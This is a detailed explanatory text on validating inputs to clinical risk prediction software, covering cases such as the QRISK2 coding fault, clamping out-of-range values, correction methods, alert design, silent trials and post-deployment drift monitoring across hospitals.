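A fault in QRISK2 shows how wrong data can pass every check on individual values. QRISK2 helps doctors decide whom to offer statins. TPP, a software company, had built it into SystmOne, a record system for general practices in England. In April 2016, TPP found that the built-in calculator was using some patients' medical histories incorrectly. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), the tool lacked some clinical codes, and there were also errors in translating QRISK2's codes into SystmOne's. TPP estimated that the fault affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients in 2,600 practices, some as far back as 2009.

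The British regulator, the MHRA (2016), confirmed that the calculator may have overestimated or underestimated patients' risk, but considered the overall risk to them from these errors low. Most errors were small, so the main danger was that one would put a patient's score on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50 per affected patient for the work of reviewing them, paid for by TPP.

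If a patient has an illness that raises the risk but the software doesn't recognise its code, the calculator receives "no" for that illness. This value is present, has the right type, belongs to the right patient and is one of the two acceptable answers, so checks on those properties won't catch the error. A consistency check might catch some cases, such as a patient who takes insulin but has no recorded diabetes. The software could also flag codes it doesn't recognise, but that wouldn't catch a code translated into the wrong illness.

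Comparing automatic and manual entry would have been more reliable. Geddes explained in *In full*, a letter to practices on behalf of NHS England, that the fault affected scores only when the software took the data from the record. If a doctor cleared the form and entered the data by hand, the score was correct. Before release, testers could have created invented patients with every relevant code, calculated each score both ways and investigated any difference.

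Errors in prenatal screening for Down's syndrome show where else checks are needed. The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* describes a program at a Sheffield hospital that combined blood results with the mother's age, weight and length of pregnancy. From January to May 2000, the millennium bug made the program miscalculate the mother's age. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that 150 women received incorrect results and four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome. Staff had noticed odd results but thought they reflected a different mix of women. A routine audit eventually found the fault.

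The software should check the calculated age as well as the date of birth, because the error arose in the calculation and a check on the date of birth alone would not have caught it. A range check would catch an impossible age, and a second, independent calculation from the date of birth would catch an age that was wrong but plausible.

The other error began in July 2009, when a staff member at a Norwich hospital entered wrong information into a risk calculator. The hospital had to recheck 2,247 tests, and 176 women had received a wrong risk rating, according to the Great Yarmouth Mercury. Twelve high-risk women had been told that their risk was low, and 164 low-risk women that it was high. In the second group, 119 women had a further test such as amniocentesis, which carries a risk of miscarriage of about 1 in 100. A six-monthly external quality check found the error. Since it affected tests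 over a long period, the wrong entry was probably a setting shared by many patients. Checks on patient data don't cover such settings, so a second person should compare the settings with the specification after every change.

### Images and signals

When a model uses images or recordings, the software needs to check how the hospital produced them. ITU suggests specifying details such as resolution, compression, X-ray voltage, use of a contrast agent and the patient's position. The software can read many of these from the information stored with the image. It should also check the body part, because a model for chest X-rays may return a confident result for a knee X-ray. The stored information can be wrong, so a separate program that recognises the body part from the image is a useful second check.

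For signals such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, the software should check the number of electrodes, the sampling rate and the recording length. A wrong sampling rate is similar to a unit error. Suppose a 10-second ECG recorded at 250 measurements per second contains 12 heartbeats. If the software uses a rate of 500, it calculates a length of 5 seconds and a heart rate of 144 beats per minute instead of 72. A length check would catch this if the model requires 10 seconds.

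Quality checks can also be too strict. ITU warns developers against excluding poor-quality MRI scans from the training data if such scans are common in practice. The training data would then not cover these scans, so the software would have to reject many of the scans it receives in routine use.

### Testing the checks

Programmers should test values just inside and just outside every limit and confirm that the software gives the right reason for each rejection. These are some tests for creatinine, with the acceptable range of 0.5 to 2.6 mg/dL and results rounded to one decimal place:

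| Test input | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 0.4 mg/dL | Not covered |
| 0.5 and 2.6 mg/dL | Accepted |
| 2.7 and 75.0 mg/dL | Not covered |
| 0 and 75.1 mg/dL | Implausible |
| 234 micromoles per litre | Accepted (2.6 mg/dL after rounding) |
| 235 micromoles per litre | Not covered (2.7 mg/dL after rounding) |
| 88 with no unit | Wrong unit |
| Empty field, "N/A" or "Unknown" | Missing |
| 1.0 mg/dL from another patient | Wrong patient |
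| 1.0 mg/dL from last year | Wrong time |

The test at 234 confirms that the software rounds before it checks the limit, since the unrounded value is 2.647 mg/dL.

Range checks can miss empty fields. Many programming languages store a missing number as a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and any comparison of NaN with a limit is false. A rule that rejects values below 0.5 or above 2.6 therefore lets NaN through, whereas a rule that accepts only values that are at least 0.5 and at most 2.6 rejects it. The two rules treat every ordinary number alike, so only a test with an empty field shows the difference.

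Testing each check separately doesn't show whether the whole path works. ITU's checklist includes testing that safety measures are effective as well as correctly implemented. For input checks, this means entering invented patients into a test copy of the record system and comparing the final predictions with ones calculated separately. Some of these patients should have faults that the software must reject, including the haemoglobin of 8.7 with the wrong unit and the creatinine of 12 that must not be replaced by an average. Albu and colleagues suggest another test for models that update their predictions during a stay. Programmers process a past admission once in full and once step by step, as the data would have arrived. If the predictions for the same moment differ, the software may be using data recorded after that moment. The hospital should repeat these tests after every update to the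 record system, because an update can change a code or a unit even if the model stays the same.

Range checks don't protect against deliberate manipulation that stays within the limits. If someone changes a creatinine result from 2.4 to 1.2 mg/dL, the logistic regression's predicted risk falls from 17% to 6%, and both creatinine values are within the acceptable range. Changing a few pixels in an image can also alter a model's output. Hospitals need other protections, such as restricting who can edit results, logging every change and comparing the value the model receives with the laboratory's original.

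## What the software does when an input fails a check

How the software should respond to a failed check depends mostly on whether the value is likely to be wrong. Staff can correct a unit error, but a dialysis patient's creatinine may really be 12 mg/dL, and asking a nurse to re-enter a correct value won't help.

| Response | When it is right | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the value again | The value is implausible, missing or in the wrong unit | Staff may type whatever the software accepts |
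| Refuse to predict | The value is real but far outside the coverage range | Staff may take a blank for a low risk |
| Predict with a warning | The value is real and just outside the range | Staff may remember the number and forget the warning |
| Clamp to the nearest limit | The value is real and so close to the limit that the prediction hardly changes | The result describes a different patient |
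| Correct from other measurements | The value is wrong and other data determine the true one | The software may replace a value that is unusual but true |
| Use a simpler model | Developers have tested that model on such patients | The dropped value may be what makes the patient unusual |
| Hand over to a clinician | The software can't resolve the failure | Nobody suitable may be available |

If a request for re-entry shows only the permitted range, users may enter a false value to get a result. For example, if the software asks for a creatinine between 0.5 and 2.6, a nurse may type 2.6 for a man on dialysis whose true value is higher. The logistic regression then returns a risk of 20%, and the record doesn't show that his creatinine was out of range. The software should therefore ask for re-entry only when the original value is probably wrong.

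Refusing to give a prediction can reduce errors, as the Dutch heart valve study suggests, but staff can misread a missing score. If a ward list sorts patients by predicted risk, a patient without a score may end up at the bottom, below people with a risk of 1%. Patients without a score need their own group in a visible place on the list.

### Clamping a 95-year-old to 85

Suppose the log-odds of death rise by 0.05 per year of age, the upper age limit is 85 and the risk at 85 is 30%. Clamping gives everyone older the same 30%. Without a limit, the model would continue the slope:

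$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{0.30}{0.70}+0.05\times(\text{age}-85).$$

| Age | Risk with clamping | Risk from the extended model |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | 30% | 31% |
| 90 | 30% | 35% |
| 95 | 30% | 41% |
| 100 | 30% | 48% |

Clamping holds the risk constant above age 85, while the extended model keeps raising it at the same rate. The data include too few patients over 85 to show which estimate is closer to the 95-year-old's true risk. If the hospital treats everyone with a risk above 35%, the programmer's choice between the two methods decides whether this patient gets treatment.

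For a patient of 86, the choice hardly matters. Developers could allow clamping only when the two predictions differ by no more than a set margin. In this example, a margin of 5 percentage points would allow clamping up to age 89. Both predictions could still be wrong, for instance if the risk jumps after 85, so the screen should show that the software changed the age.

*Stratification of Length of Stay Prediction following Surgical Cytoreduction* (Laios, Dantas De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool from Leeds that predicts how long a woman will stay in hospital after surgery for advanced ovarian cancer. The tool uses nine inputs. If an entry is out of range, the interface clamps it by resetting it to the nearest limit.

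The tool's limits are the lowest and highest values in the cohort. It accepts blood loss of up to 4,000 mL, but 90% of the patients lost 900 mL or less. It changes an entry of 5,000 mL to 4,000 mL, although the cohort has little data near that value either.

The albumin limits show a worse problem. Laios and colleagues give them as 27 to 49 g/dL, but the unit must be grams per litre, since a normal albumin is about 4 g/dL. If the interface also says g/dL, a user who follows the label would enter a normal result as 3.9. The tool would reset this to 27, the lowest albumin in the cohort. Low albumin is associated with longer hospital stays, so the prediction would probably be too long. An error message would have alerted the user to the wrong unit.

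Software should clamp a value only after it has passed the plausibility check. Clamping also can't fix an unusual combination of values. If a woman has a sodium of 146 and a chloride of 95, both values are within their limits, so clamping changes neither.

### What PREVENT and QRISK3 do

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations estimate the 10-year and 30-year risk of cardiovascular disease in adults who don't yet have it. Mayer (2026) lists their numerical limits in the documentation for *An Implementation of the PREVENT and Pooled Cohort Equations*, a free software package.

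| Input | Limits in the equations | Limits in Mayer's package |
|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 30–79 | Same |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 90–200 | 90–180 |
| Total cholesterol (mg/dL) | 130–320 | Same |
| HDL cholesterol (mg/dL) | 20–100 | Same |
| Kidney function, eGFR (mL/min/1.73 m²) | 15–140 | Same |
| Body mass index, BMI (kg/m²) | 18.5–39.9 | Same |
| HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar (%, optional) | 3–15 | 4.5–15 |
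| Urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio (mg/g, optional) | 0.1–25,000 | Same |

Mayer narrowed two of the ranges for different reasons. The upper limit of 180 for systolic pressure is an intended-use limit, because someone above it has a more urgent problem than their 10-year risk. A patient with a pressure of 190 therefore gets no estimate from this package but could get one from software that uses the wider range. The lower limit for HbA1c is a plausibility limit, because an HbA1c of 3% would mean an average blood glucose of 39 mg/dL, which Mayer considers neither realistic nor safe.

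According to the American Heart Association, the official PREVENT calculator gives no estimate if any required input is missing or out of range. Yet the same guidance says that risk "could still be estimated with the closest in-range value", with a caution that the result may be too high or too low. A user who follows this advice clamps the value by hand. If a doctor enters 79 for a patient of 88, the calculator can't detect the substitution, because 79 is a valid age. The association's *PREVENT Equations Quickstart Guide* repeats the advice, although it also lists people with out-of-range values among those for whom the equations are not validated.

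Elation Health's *PREVENT Calculator*, which is built into a commercial record system, clamps out-of-range values automatically. It flags the value, calculates with the nearest permitted one and labels the result "directional". This is more transparent than clamping by hand because the flag appears with the result. But "directional" is a poor label because it doesn't show the doctor whether the estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

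The example on Elation Health's help page doesn't quite follow that rule. For a patient with a BMI of 41, the screen shows dashes in place of the heart failure estimates but still gives a risk level for atherosclerotic disease, which includes heart attacks and most strokes. PREVENT uses BMI to predict heart failure, so withholding only the affected estimates is a reasonable compromise. It would be less reasonable if the developers had also excluded people with a BMI of 40 or more from the data for the other equations.

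Elation Health also flags the calculator as inappropriate if the patient's problem list includes end-stage kidney disease, so the man on dialysis would trigger that warning. Clamping his kidney function to 15 would instead treat him as someone who may not need dialysis.

QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, estimates 10-year risk in the United Kingdom. The QRISK demonstration site, which is not for clinical use, gives an age range of 25 to 84, but its form gives no limits for blood pressure or BMI. A code comment in the software package *QRISK3 2017ver9* gives a range of 1 to 11 for the ratio of total to HDL cholesterol.

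How QRISK3 handles a failed input depends on the software that runs it. According to *QRISK3 Calculator*, a help page for one clinical system, that system excludes patients aged 85 and over and requires BMI, systolic blood pressure and the cholesterol ratio before it calculates a score. Software from another supplier, Full Health Medical, requires only one measurement, the cholesterol ratio, and uses estimated data if blood pressure or BMI is blank. A patient with no recorded BMI could therefore get a score from the second system but not the first.

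ClinRisk, the company named in the notice on the QRISK3 source code, makes users responsible for checking that their copy gives the same results as the original. Hospitals should include blank and out-of-range inputs in that comparison, since the systems handle them differently.

### Correcting values with Trust-MAPS

Sometimes other measurements determine what a wrong value should have been. Mean arterial pressure is roughly one-third of the systolic pressure plus two-thirds of the diastolic. If the systolic pressure is 120 and the mean is 90, the diastolic pressure should be about 75.

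Arora, Mortagy and colleagues (2023) extend this idea to 30 measurements in *Improving Clinical Decision Support through Interpretable Machine Learning and Error Handling*. Their method, Trust-MAPS, works on six hours of intensive care data at a time. Three doctors wrote the rules, which include limits on each measurement, limits on how fast some can change, and relations such as the one between blood pressures. The software fills in missing values and scales each measurement by its healthy range. It then finds the values $x$ that satisfy all the rules, called the set $P$, with the smallest total squared change from the recorded data:

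$$\min_{x\in P}\sum_{v,t}\left(\text{data}_{v,t}-x_{v,t}\right)^2,$$

where $v$ is the measurement and $t$ the hour. Mathematicians call this a projection. If a single value is out of range and no other rule applies, projection is the same as clamping. The upper limit for creatinine is 20 mg/dL, for example, so the method would change the 73.8 in Persaud and colleagues' patient to 20, even though the measurement was real.

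Projection can also spread an error to correct readings. Suppose a patient's six hourly temperature readings should all be 37.0 °C, but someone types the third as 370. The rules allow at most 45 °C and a change of at most 2 °C per hour. Minimizing the total change under the published formula gives 41, 43, 45, 43, 41 and 39 °C. The five correct readings rise because the formula treats all readings as equally trustworthy. Deleting the impossible value first and interpolating between its neighbours would have given 37 °C throughout.

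The medical rules can be wrong too. Base excess falls when acid builds up in the blood, and one rule requires that if it is zero or below, either lactate must be at least 6 or bicarbonate at most 10. But Arora and colleagues give −2 to 2 as the healthy range for base excess, so many healthy people would break this rule. A moderately ill patient with a base excess of −8, a lactate of 3 and a bicarbonate of 16 would also break it. The smallest change that satisfies the rule lowers this patient's bicarbonate to 10, which makes the patient look much sicker.

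Even so, the method improved predictions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in data on 40,336 patients. The AUROC was 79% without Trust-MAPS, 83% with a standard imputation method, and 88% with Trust-MAPS's corrected values. Adding scores for how far each measurement was from its healthy range raised it to 91%. But when Arora and colleagues applied the corrections to a stronger existing model, its AUROC rose only from 89.4% to 90.3%, so much of the larger gain probably reflects a weak baseline. Better predictions also don't show that the corrected values are closer to the true ones.

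A safer use of projection is to find errors without correcting them. Arora and colleagues point out that any change the method makes signals a possible error. The software could show staff the values it would have changed and let them check the originals.

### Falling back on a simpler model or a clinician

When an input fails a check, the software can use a simpler model that doesn't need it. PREVENT has separate equations for patients with and without HbA1c, a urine test and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation, so a doctor who lacks these can still get an estimate. Similarly, NHS Health Check guidance in England temporarily allowed some providers to run QRISK3 with only the older QRISK2 fields.

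Discarding a value because it is extreme is riskier than predicting without one that was never measured. By default, Mayer's package discards an invalid optional input, notifies the user and runs a simpler equation. Suppose a patient with diabetes has an HbA1c of 16%, just above the limit. The simpler equation includes her diabetes but not how poorly controlled it is, so it probably underestimates her risk. The package also has a strict setting that gives no prediction in such cases, which is better when staff have confirmed the extreme value.

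Requiring a minimum number of inputs is only a partial safeguard. *Early prediction of acute necrotizing pancreatitis by artificial intelligence* (Kiss, Pintér and colleagues, 2022) presents an online calculator for the risk that part of an inflamed pancreas will die. The calculator filters out invalid values and requires at least five of the model's 31 predictors, so a user can leave 26 blank. Kiss and colleagues found that blood glucose and C-reactive protein were among the most influential predictors, but a minimum of five doesn't guarantee that either is entered. Requiring the most influential predictors by name would be better. The calculator shows a confidence interval only if the user ticks a box, so those who most need to see the uncertainty may never see it.

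A trial protocol from India, *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini K, Ajee K L and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that monitors patients after heart bypass surgery and estimates their risk of returning to hospital within 30 days. If an important predictor is missing, such as how well the heart pumps, the system issues an "incomplete data advisory", lowers the stated confidence and asks a clinician to review the case. It doesn't impute the missing value.

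The protocol doesn't make clear whether the clinician still sees a risk score. It describes lowering the confidence of the prediction, but also says that the system uses risk estimates only when the inputs meet its quality criteria. The score comes from a logistic regression, which can't produce one if a predictor's value is missing. Developers who plan to show a low-confidence score need to specify how the software calculates it.

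The protocol is clearer about other failures. Patients are prompted to repeat a poor heart recording. If a patient misses the daily check-ins for more than 48 hours, the system sends reminders, and after 72 hours a nurse phones. A hospital's handover rule should be as specific about who acts and when, because "refer to clinician" may leave everyone assuming that someone else will act.

### Messages that staff can act on

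A good message names the input, its value and unit, the reason for the failure and what to do next. These examples use the made-up hospital's limits:

| Failure | Message |
|---|---|
| Implausible value | Creatinine of 88 mg/dL is probably an error. Check the result and its unit. |
| Value not covered | No prediction. Creatinine is 12.0 mg/dL, and the model's data support predictions only up to 2.6. This does not mean the risk is low. If the result is correct, do not change it. |
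| Combination not covered | No prediction. Sodium of 146 with chloride of 95 is very rare in the model's data. Check both results. If they are correct, assess the patient without the model. |
| Clamped value | Risk calculated for age 85. The patient is 86, so the true risk may differ. |

"Low confidence" is a poor substitute for any of these. It implies that the number is roughly right, and staff can't tell from it whether to correct an entry or assess the patient without the model.

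Staff learn to ignore messages that rarely need action. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients a week fail a check, 45 because they are unusual and five because of a unit error. If all 50 trigger the same pop-up, nine out of ten pop-ups need no correction, and staff may start closing them without reading. It is better to interrupt staff only for the five probable errors and, for the other 45, to show a note where the prediction would have been.

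If a model recalculates every hour, one patient whose creatinine stays above the accepted range triggers 72 identical messages in three days. The software should show the message once and repeat it only if the value changes or fails the check for a different reason.

### Overrides and the log

Staff need a way to confirm a value that looks impossible but is real, such as the creatinine of 73.8 mg/dL. Confirming the value doesn't add similar patients to the training data, so the override should clear only the plausibility check. The coverage check should still withhold the prediction.

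Letting clinicians disregard a prediction is sensible with any model, but it doesn't require letting them override a failed check to force a prediction from unsupported inputs. In the Indian trial, clinicians can disregard the system's recommendations, and their two-hour training covers when they must do so.

For each failed check, the log should record:

- the original value, its unit and its source
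- the check that failed and the version of the specification
- the message and any prediction that staff saw
- what the user did, with a reason for any override
- any value that replaced the original, and who or what changed it

A hospital can use the log to detect staff clamping values by hand. In the made-up hospital, well under 1% of patients have a creatinine of exactly 2.6 mg/dL, the limit of the accepted range. If 20% of the values that staff enter after a range failure are exactly 2.6, they are probably typing the limit to get a result.

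Accuracy figures don't measure how clinicians react to a missing or flagged prediction. Laios, Kiss and Arora and their colleagues mainly report how well their models predict, not what doctors do when the software resets, filters or corrects an input. The Indian trial is designed to record how often alerts occur and how quickly nurses respond, with results expected in early 2028. But it compares the whole system with standard care, so even a clear benefit wouldn't show whether the incomplete-data notice contributed. To test clinicians' reactions directly, a hospital could show some wards a refusal and others a prediction with a warning for patients just outside a limit, then compare the decisions that follow.

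## Testing the limits at a new hospital and keeping them current

A model's coverage limits come from its training data, so they stay the same when the model moves to a new hospital. But the share of patients outside those limits can change, and so can what the input values mean. The hospital can check for both changes in a silent trial, which runs the software on real patients' data without showing clinicians the predictions.

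### A silent run before first use

A second hospital that wants to use the made-up hospital's model should first test the limits on its own recent admissions, because it already knows many of their outcomes. It should then connect the software to live data for several weeks, since old records don't show every fault. *P-WIN deployment* (2026) describes a 90-day silent run in a children's intensive care unit in which some requests for patient data failed.

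Staff count the failures for each predictor and patient group, compare them with the number expected from the training data, and look up a sample of the failed records. For 2,000 admissions, the result might look like this:

| Failure | Expected | Found | What staff discover | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride missing | 20 | 310 | Nearly all are night samples, which arrive under a different code | Data fault: correct the code and rerun |
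| Creatinine between 45 and 190 | 0 | 120 | All come from one laboratory, at about 88 times the usual level | Unit difference: convert and rerun |
| Creatinine between 2.7 and 14 | 8 | 88 | The values are correct, and most of the patients are on dialysis | Different patients: keep refusing |

The software flags the second group's values above 75 as implausible and the rest as not covered. Staff who looked at only one type of flag would underestimate the unit problem.

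The 88 patients in the last row are only 4.4% of admissions. But if 80 of them were among the 100 patients on the kidney ward, the model's input checks would reject 80% of that ward's patients. In that case, the hospital should exclude the ward from the model's intended use until developers have trained or tested the model on such patients.

Staff should also compare a sample of accepted values with the original records, because some errors, such as a haemoglobin result in the wrong unit, pass every check.

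A real difference between patient groups can distract investigators from a data fault. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC was 90% in the original test but 50% in the silent trial, where it labelled every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 51%.

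The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG before running the model, the AUROC rose to about 85%. The team then retrained the model with the new data included, and its AUROC reached 91% to 92% in a second silent trial. A hospital should therefore rule out data faults before it attributes a poor result to differences in its patients.

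There is no standard procedure for testing limits at a new hospital or keeping them current. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found no clear guidance on silent trials and large differences in how teams run them. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025), the length of a trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. A few weeks may be enough to test the input checks, but a model that predicts death within a year needs at least another year of follow-up, unless the hospital tests it on older admissions.

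### One model in three Dutch hospitals

Predictions can be wrong even when the inputs pass the checks, and a Dutch study shows how large the error can be. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) studied Pacmed Critical, a commercial model that helps doctors decide when a patient can leave intensive care. It estimates the patient's risk of readmission or death within seven days of leaving.

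The study used records of 44,837 patients: 10,092 from Maasstad, 19,417 from OLVG and 15,328 from Amsterdam UMC. Dam and colleagues trained one model at each hospital and a fourth on the combined data from Maasstad and OLVG. All four used the same 52 predictors and the same method, which adds up many small decision trees. The AUROCs (%) were:

| Patients from | Maasstad model | OLVG model | Amsterdam UMC model | Combined model |
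|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 70.9 | 70.5 | 69.2 | 70.9 |
| OLVG | 68.9 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 69.7 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 71.1 |

Models usually did worse away from home, with the largest losses at Amsterdam UMC. Combining two hospitals' data helped only slightly there.

The average predicted risks show a more serious problem. The table compares them with the share of patients who were readmitted or died (all in %).

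| Patients | Maasstad model | OLVG model | Combined model | Amsterdam UMC model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLVG, heart surgery | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Amsterdam UMC, heart surgery | 6.0 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Amsterdam UMC, all others | 7.6 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 8.1 | 9.2 |

For heart surgery patients at Amsterdam UMC, the models from elsewhere overestimated the risk of readmission or death about three- to fourfold. Among the roughly 1,436 such patients in each test set, the OLVG model predicted about 122 readmissions or deaths, but only about 32 occurred. Doctors who trusted it might have kept many patients in intensive care longer than necessary.

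Poor coverage probably doesn't explain the OLVG model's error. About half of OLVG's patients had heart surgery, so the training data included thousands of them. The model also ranked the Amsterdam UMC heart surgery patients almost as well as the local model did (AUROC 75.6% vs. 77.3%). Maasstad doesn't perform heart surgery, yet its model's average prediction was closer to the observed rate than the OLVG model's.

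Dam and colleagues suggest that the hospitals' surgical techniques and discharge rules may explain the difference. For example, OLVG mostly uses minimally invasive surgery, and each hospital follows a strict local protocol for these patients. A check on blood pressure or albumin can't detect differences in technique or discharge rules.

A predictor's meaning can also depend on the hospital. Two of the hospitals recorded CK-MB, an enzyme from heart muscle, but one measured its mass and the other its activity. Dam and colleagues therefore used only whether staff had ordered the test, and this became the most important predictor in the Amsterdam UMC model. An input check would accept "yes" at any hospital, even though who gets the test depends partly on local habits.

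Each hospital also had an autoencoder that scored how unfamiliar a patient was. On OLVG's patients, the correlation between the Maasstad and OLVG scores was 0.48, rising to 0.87 without the heart surgery patients. The autoencoders evidently responded to this type of patient, which was missing from Maasstad's data.

All the models performed worse on patients above the 99th percentile of the novelty score. That supports withholding predictions for the most unfamiliar patients, but the group is small. In a test set of about 3,000 Amsterdam UMC patients, the top 1% is about 30 people. At the average rate, about two of them would be readmitted or die. Below the 99th percentile, the models from outside Amsterdam UMC performed about equally well at all scores. A cut-off there would therefore not have excluded most of the heart surgery patients whose risk was overestimated.

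Coverage can be adequate while calibration is badly wrong, so input limits can't replace a local test of the predictions. The hospital also has to test them separately for each large patient group. Suppose Amsterdam UMC lowered all the OLVG model's log-odds by the same amount to correct the overall average. The average prediction for heart surgery patients would still be about 5%, more than twice the observed rate. For everyone else it would fall to about 7%, which is too low.

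### Differences between centres

Patients differ between hospitals even when the hospitals use the same admission criteria. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of women with an ovarian tumour at 17 centres in seven countries. In the nine largest centres, the average age ranged from 43 to 56 and the median tumour diameter from 49 to 70 mm. Cancer centres within Italy also differed from one another. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at cancer centres and 10% at the other centres.

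Limits on age and diameter would barely detect these differences. The standard deviation of age within a centre was 14 to 19 years, so most women at any centre would be within the age range of every other centre.

Some differences come from the people who record the data. In another study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, depending on the clinician. A survey found that some clinicians asked about it more thoroughly than others and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

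Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local validation study before a hospital uses a model, and cite a rule of thumb that such studies need at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome. At Amsterdam UMC's rate of 2.2%, collecting 100 events would take about 4,500 heart surgery patients, or roughly 12 years of admissions. But a large error shows up much sooner. In one year, with about 380 such patients, the OLVG model would predict 32 events, but about eight would occur.

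Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that hospitals should repeat local validation regularly, because a good result soon goes out of date. For example, Van Calster and colleagues report that the average risk predicted by EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, rose from 5.6% to 7.6% in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model's AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate of risk.

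### What to monitor after launch

Many hospitals do little to monitor their AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those hospitals had no continuous check for changes in the data. In an interview for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), the chief medical informatics officer of a large academic centre said that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything".

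Input monitoring is useful because it gives results before outcomes are known. A hospital can count failed checks the same day, while outcomes for a sepsis model in *Validation is not enough* (2026) typically took three to 14 days to become available.

The hospital should track both the failure rate and the distribution of each predictor. Suppose 500 patients a week have a sodium test, and the limits normally reject 2% of the results, or 10 a week. An alarm set at 20 failures a week would go off by chance about once in six years. With 20 such predictors, there would be about three false alarms a year, which staff could easily investigate.

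Suppose a new analyser reads sodium 0.6 mmol/L too high. The expected number of failures rises only from 10 to 11 a week, which is too small a change to notice. But the weekly average sodium has a standard error of 0.13 mmol/L, so a shift of 0.6 is obvious within a week. With 20 patients a week, the standard error would be 0.67 and the shift would take months to confirm. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) also found that detection depends heavily on the number of patients.

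*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes such a change at Clalit Health Services in Israel, which monitors the inputs of a model that predicts hospital admission from 48 predictors. In mid-2023 the monitoring system detected a shift in LDH, a blood enzyme, and staff traced it to a new test kit introduced that March. The model uses each patient's latest result, so the distribution changed gradually as patients had new tests. A simulation showed that after 18 months the uncorrected values would have changed the predicted risk by more than 1 percentage point for only about 1% of patients. The harm would have been small, but a shift in a more important predictor could have caused much more.

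Hospitals should also monitor how often staff order each test and how old the results are. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) simulated monitoring with records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals, looking for changes in a model's outputs. An upgrade to the troponin test, which detects heart damage, caused no detectable shift, but changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests at one hospital did, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 12 points.

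Old results caused a more dangerous problem in Bern, where Noori and colleagues logged an intensive care model for 114 days. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 18% when the last lactate result was under two hours old and 1% when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients they aren't worried about. Lactate could still be within its range, so only a limit on the age of the result would have caught the problem.

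*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial monitoring platform on past chest X-rays in the United Kingdom. The platform flagged 78 of 898 images at one site, and the study reports that 90% of these had a real quality problem, such as poor positioning. The 90% figure is encouraging, but little can be learned from the number of flags, because the method sets its threshold near the 90th percentile of the same images and so would flag nearly 10% of any set. At the second site, the platform deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. Hospitals should keep their logs long enough to investigate a slow change.

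### A broken feed or a changing population

When failures rise, staff first need to know whether the data or the patients have changed. These signs help:

| Sign | Suggests a broken data feed | Suggests a changing population |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Overnight, often after a software update | Over weeks or months |
| Predictors affected | One, or all those from one source | Several that are medically related |
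| Values | Missing, identical or off by a fixed factor | Varied and believable |
| Location | One device, laboratory or interface | Wherever that type of patient goes |
| Original records | Differ from what the model received | Match what the model received |

None of these signs is conclusive. An outbreak or a new ward can change the patient mix within days, and a new assay can change test results while the records still match. Staff should therefore check a few original records and ask the laboratory what it has changed.

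Before introducing a model, the hospital should decide who can switch it off, as Marcus Schabacker, head of the US nonprofit ECRI, advised at a conference in November 2026 (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI has a contract with the FDA to help develop ways of evaluating AI devices in use, and is looking for hospitals to take part. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), there are no settled standards yet for how often to review a model or what result should trigger action.

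### When to revise the limits

Developers should recompute the limits whenever they retrain the model, because the training data have changed. The new range can be narrower than the old one. In the Toronto simulation, the best updates used only the previous 60 days of data. A hospital with 500 admissions a week would have about 4,300 patients in that time. If their ages matched those in the earlier example, about 66 would be within two years of age 90, fewer than the 139 that the count rule requires. The updated model may still predict well for very old patients, but the developers would have to test that.

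A new assay usually calls for converting its results rather than changing the limit. Suppose a new creatinine assay reads 0.2 mg/dL higher than the old one, so a patient who would have had a result of 2.5 now has 2.7 and fails the check. Raising the limit to 2.8 would allow her result to pass, but the logistic regression would overestimate her odds of death by 22%. Subtracting 0.2 from every new result before the check corrects both problems. If the two assays have no stable relationship, the developers need to retrain the model on results from the new assay.

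When a hospital starts treating a new group of patients, it should review the model's intended use and do a new silent run. If it opens a dialysis unit, for example, it shouldn't recompute the coverage range from its current patients. Many of them would have a creatinine of 12, so the new range would accept that value even though the model's training data still contain no patients with it.

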